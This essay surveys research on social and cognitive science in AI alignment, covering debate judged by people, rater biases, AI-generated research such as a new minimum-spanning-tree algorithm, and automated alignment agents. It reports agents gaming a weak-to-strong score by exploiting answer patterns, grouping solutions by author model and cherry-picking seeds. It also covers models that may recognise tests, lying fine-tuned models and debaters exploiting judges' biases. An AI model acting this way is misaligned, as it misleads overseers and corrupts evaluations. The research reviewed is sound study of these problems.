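The case for involving social scientists doesn't depend on AI resembling a brain. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) argues that if people's answers train an AI system, errors in those answers become part of the alignment problem. The paper concentrates on debate between models, judged by people. Debate could lead a good judge to correct answers that the judge would never have found alone, but the debaters would learn to exploit a judge's biases. There may be a threshold of judging ability that separates these outcomes, and nobody knew whether people were above or below it.

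Language models couldn't yet debate well in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed having people debate instead. In one trial, two players argued over whether a picture hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel at the end. The honest player usually won. But Irving and Askell distrusted this result because a judge could expose the liar by demanding many details in 15 seconds, and an AI might be better than people at lying that fast.

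They also tried debates between experts on a question from theoretical computer science. Even the layperson who was present at the debate picked the liar, because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest expert never noticed. It is hard to see how computer science alone could have predicted that problem. In the next debate, they let the judge ask questions.

Irving and Askell wanted to know whether some people are reliably better judges, whether training helps, and whether skill in one subject carries over to another. They were encouraged by forecasting research, which found that some amateurs consistently did better than many professionals and that a short course in probability improved people's forecasts for a year or more. Testing judges requires questions with known answers, but developers want to use debate on questions without known answers, so they have to assume that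 the judges' skill will transfer.

OpenAI was already hiring social scientists for this work when Irving and Askell announced the paper. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since taken up the programme. The questions in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda include whether developers should give more weight to confident raters, and whether they should let raters discuss an answer before scoring it.

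The results so far have mostly been warnings. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people difficult questions and access to a model that was right 75% of the time. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This helped when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

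Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful experiment, in which people working with a model had beaten both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They may have done well overall by answering what they knew and trusting the model on the rest. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know. Debates have a similar weakness. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative rhetoric shifted people's verdicts by about nine percentage points towards whichever side used it.

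Psychologists' measures can also help researchers study misbehaving models. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to show narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism. The narcissistic models lied the most, and in a human sample, narcissism was also the trait most closely linked to lying. That match might only mean that the models were trained on a lot of text about narcissists.

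Voudouris and colleagues say that cognitive science has so far had a limited role in how companies build frontier AI. They also raise the problem that people's values depend on context and change over time, and that talking to AI systems may itself change them. A developer who trains a model on today's preferences may therefore produce a model that changes those preferences, and a better judging procedure can't solve that problem.

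### Does the record on capabilities carry over?

Few components of current AI systems came from the study of brains, and most of those that did are old. This history is not a good reason to expect little from brain-inspired alignment, because alignment research differs from capabilities research in how researchers test ideas, in its subject matter, and in what they can conclude from the human example.

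Researchers could test ideas about capabilities regardless of where they came from. They dropped AlexNet's brain-inspired normalisation when it stopped improving results, and adopted dropout because it lowered error rates. They had many chances to test brain-inspired ideas on the same benchmarks as other ideas, though some ran badly on the available chips. Brain-inspired ideas make up a small share of those still in use, and this is evidence about how useful they were.

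Alignment researchers don't have an equally good filter. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* agenda calls for tests of behaviour that people can't efficiently oversee, and of models that might try to deceive their testers. A model could pass an ordinary test because it is honest or because it recognises the test. So the fact that developers use few brain-inspired alignment methods is weaker evidence against those methods than it would be if the methods were meant to improve capabilities.

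That is a reason to try ideas from more fields, but it doesn't make any particular idea more likely to work. Weak tests also let bad ideas survive, so an appealing story about empathy could attract support for years without anyone finding out whether it applies to machines. The difference is smaller for problems researchers can measure fairly well, such as flattery or cheating on programming tasks, so the record on capabilities is a better guide for those.

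Behavioural science has a stronger claim because of its subject matter. Developers can measure whether a network recognises cats without a theory of vision, but RLHF relies on raters' judgments. Psychologists and behavioural economists study human judgment directly, and they had described several of its faults long before language models existed. This is a reason to pay them to examine how developers collect and use human judgments, but not a reason to expect much from research on synapses or brain anatomy, which has no such direct connection to the raters.

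The remedies may still come from outside behavioural science. Irving, who called for social scientists, took the structure of debate from complexity theory. UK AISI's alignment team expects researchers can state many of the gaps in alignment as problems in existing fields, such as theoretical computer science. A psychologist may discover that judges miss a certain kind of false argument, and a mathematician may then have to find rules under which that argument loses.

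Humans are also weaker evidence that alignment is possible than that general intelligence is. A single brain proves that general intelligence is possible, but trustworthy people prove only that a mind with ordinary human abilities and power can be trustworthy. Their limited abilities and power may be part of what keeps them trustworthy. Someone who could think ten times faster and needed nobody's cooperation might not remain so.

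Marblestone mentions Hinton's suggestion, which seems to avoid this objection because a baby manages to control a mother who is far more intelligent and powerful. Byrnes's framework could turn the suggestion into a research programme by asking which signals from the baby trigger which rewards in the mother. But evolution had millions of years to adjust those rewards and discard the versions that failed, while developers of a very powerful AI might not be able to recover from a failure.

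## AI systems as a source of research ideas

Nearly all the ideas traced so far came from people, each of whom knew a few fields well. By late 2026 some come from AI systems trained on the literature of every field, which makes an idea's discipline harder to establish. The grades of influence depend partly on what the inventors had read. For example, Samuel probably didn't draw on Bellman, because neither seems to have known the other's work. A language model was probably trained on both, so we can't rule out either one as a source that way. We can still compare the parts of a finished method with earlier work.

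### The minimum-spanning-tree algorithm

A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. On 23 November 2026, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They write that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they then verified, simplified and clarified them. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes this statement and calls finding such an algorithm a huge problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson's wife, Dana, had spent about two years on it.

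The textbook method sorts the links by cost and adds each one unless it would close a loop. Sorting a billion links takes up to about 29 comparisons per link, and that number grows with the network. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found a method whose average work per link stays constant, but it relies on random choices. Bernard Chazelle's method of 2000 needs no randomness, and its work per link grows too slowly to matter in practice.

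Khanna and colleagues removed that last bit of growth using a 2002 result by Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran, who had designed an algorithm that is as fast as any deterministic one can be, up to a constant factor. Its running time is proportional to the smallest number of cost comparisons that always suffices, but they couldn't say what that number was. Khanna and colleagues therefore only had to prove that a fixed number of comparisons per link is enough, even if working out which links to compare takes astronomically long.

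Their proof uses a procedure called Find and Project, which Bosagh Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, adapts and improves. It depends on a familiar rule, that a link from A to B is unnecessary if other links that cost no more already connect A to B. Checking this separately for every link would take too many comparisons. In outline, Bosagh Zadeh's version works like this:

1. Each point lists its cheapest links to a fixed number of neighbours.
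2. The algorithm picks a small set of points, called portals, so that every full list includes at least one.
3. It replaces a link from A to B with a link of the same cost between A's portal and B's portal. The portals form a much smaller network.
4. It repeats the procedure on that network. If links that cost no more already connect the two portals, there is also a route from A to B through the portals, and the original link can go.

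The last step works only if the links from A and B to their portals cost no more than the original link. Much of the proof limits the number of exceptions, which an exact method then handles.

The second step shows why it helps to count only comparisons. Suppose each list has 700 entries. If we make each point a portal with probability 1/100, a given list contains no portal with probability 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.09%. Adding one portal for each such list brings the average total to about 1.1% of the points. Some set of portals must be at least as small as the average, and a computer can find it by trying every set, without comparing any costs.

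These pieces have known sources. Otakar Borůvka's 1926 method, which he devised for planning an electricity network, already shrank the network and repeated the process on the smaller one. The 1995 algorithm used a partial tree to discard links, but built that tree from a random sample. The argument for portals is the probabilistic method, which Paul Erdős popularized in the 1940s. All of this is standard in discrete mathematics and the theory of algorithms. The combination was new, and experts who knew the tools had missed it for more than twenty years, but it didn't require ideas from distant disciplines.

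Other researchers improved the result within days. In a preprint dated 27 November, L. Eriksson showed that 944 comparisons per link always suffice. Bosagh Zadeh reduced this to under 5.824, and proved that some networks need more than 1.641. Bosagh Zadeh also acknowledges using OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex to develop the arguments. (The counts leave out all other computation, so they don't describe a practical program.)

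### Choosing experiments

Machine-learning research, unlike a proof, depends on experiments, so researchers have to decide which ones are worth the computing time. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models make that decision. They wrote eight open-ended problems like those AI companies work on, such as choosing text for pretraining or modelling people's preferences.

The model under test describes an experiment, and a fixed coding agent writes the code, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the results. The model then chooses the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. The experts first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field, and they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results.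 At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

The main measure is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. If the expert took 20 hours and the model took 10, the ratio is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, and each of its runs cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are only eight problems and the results differ greatly between them.

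This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of the final result, regardless of how long it took to reach, has doubled only every 14.6 months and hasn't accelerated. Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, whereas the strongest experts first measured how much scores vary by chance and later ignored improvements smaller than that.

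Jaffe and Sherburn also assessed how original the work was by having a language model search the literature and sort 540 of the models' submissions into four classes, from tuning a known recipe to inventing a new component. None counted as an invention, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs. This may reflect the problems more than the models, because the experts invented nothing either. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% changed one.

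### Agents working on alignment

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report the most detailed experiment on automated alignment research. They gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a small version of the problem people would face in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labeled examples, often wrongly, and the agents had to train a stronger model using only those labels. In the main task, the labels were the weak model's guesses about which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

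The score is the share of the lost performance that a method recovers:

(method − weak model) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak model).

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model is right 80% of the time when trained on true labels and 75% when trained with the new method, the score is 15/20, or 0.75. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The human score is a weak comparison because the two researchers were adjusting known methods and had much less working time.

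Most of the methods that Wen and colleagues describe have recognisable ancestors:

| Score | What the method does | Closest earlier sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | Finds a direction in the strong model's activity that may separate true from false, then improves the weights by random variation and selection | Interpretability probes; evolution strategies, an engineering method from the 1960s |
| 0.78 | Estimates when the weak model tends to be wrong, and works out the most probable true label | Statistics |
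| 0.75 | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the strong model's own way of grouping them | Statistics |
| 0.68 | Trains first on the labels the weak model is surest of, then on all of them | Information theory; Elman's 1993 work on networks that "start small" |

The second method closely resembles one that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 to estimate patients' true condition from doctors' conflicting assessments. But machine-learning researchers had been using that approach on unreliable labels for years, so the agent didn't have to look outside the machine-learning literature to find it.

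The methods did not always transfer. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on new tasks, which were to check answers to mathematics and programming problems. The best method worked on both, but the other failed on programming. When they tried the 0.78 method on a much larger model with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, which is small enough to be noise. They suspect they set it up badly.

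The agents also gamed the score. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could ignore the weak model. On the programming task, Wen and colleagues had mixed solutions from many models to hide any telltale style, but the agents grouped the solutions by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups were more often correct. They also tried different random seeds and kept the ones that scored well. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours.

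Other agents have worked on narrower problems. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that retrains models to reduce flattery, political bias and some ways of getting round safety training. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on agents that search the literature and propose a fix for one alignment failure at a time. An objective benchmark measures whether each fix works.

### Whether models will carry ideas between fields

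Models are trained on literature from across the disciplines, so they might carry ideas between fields more easily than people do. The history of AI methods offers some support for this, because researchers often solved problems that another field had already solved. Bradley and Terry, for example, rediscovered Zermelo's formula. A model trained on both literatures could have pointed out the match.

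So far there is little evidence that models adapt ideas from other fields unprompted. Jaffe and Sherburn report that even the strongest submissions did not do so in any non-obvious way. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, agents that chose their own starting points soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the strong model learn from its own predictions. Agents that were each assigned a different starting direction explored more widely, improved faster and ended with higher scores. The directions clearly mattered, though the newsletter Import AI (2026) exaggerates in calling them people's only meaningful contribution to the research, since people also chose the problem and built the tests.

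The agents may therefore have knowledge they don't use. An easy test would be to assign one agent to econometrics, another to animal learning and a third to the law of evidence, then compare their results with those of agents assigned only to machine learning. At the $22 an hour that Wen and colleagues paid, this would cost far less than hiring specialists.

### Checkable and open-ended questions

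The other expectation is that AI will advance fastest where answers can be checked and lag on conceptual questions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. One likely cause is that developers now train models by reinforcement learning on checkable answers but have no equally reliable reward for a good question or a useful definition.

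Mathematics fits this expectation best. On the day Khanna and colleagues posted their algorithm, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the 1970s. Aaronson notes that a computer can check both proofs.

The gap is harder to measure in experimental work. Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of their problems so that the model no longer knew how its work would be scored. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts knew the scoring rule. TasteVal gives every participant a problem to solve, so it can't measure whether a model would pick one worth solving.

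In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using experienced researchers' preferences as the answer key. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the key 60% of the time, while the team estimates that an experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time. Models may be behind at this skill, but the researchers who made the key had discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, which the models couldn't do. Before that discussion, and before the team kept only the most confident judgments, other researchers agreed with the labels just 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

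Models may also be able to learn such judgment in fields with enough records of past decisions. In management research, language models trained on journals' past decisions sorted research pitches by quality better than panels of editors did, while models without this training barely beat chance. Alignment research is much younger and has no comparable record. A model trained this way would also learn what reviewers accept, including their mistakes.

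A researcher can make part of a vague question checkable by turning it into a theorem or a measurement, as Irving and colleagues did when they used complexity theory to analyse debate. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to the problem they study would let weak supervisors train models on tasks nobody can score directly. But some questions, such as whose preferences a model should follow when people disagree, don't become checkable just because someone attaches a score to them.

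Automating research on questions that are hard to check could also be dangerous. Anthropic cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that people may miss an automated researcher's errors in such work because human judgment is flawed. Wen and colleagues caught their agents' shortcuts on tasks with known answers, but alignment researchers often lack such tasks. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to move from generating and testing ideas to designing measures that agents can improve on without exploiting them. That would make the psychometricians' concern with validity more important to alignment.
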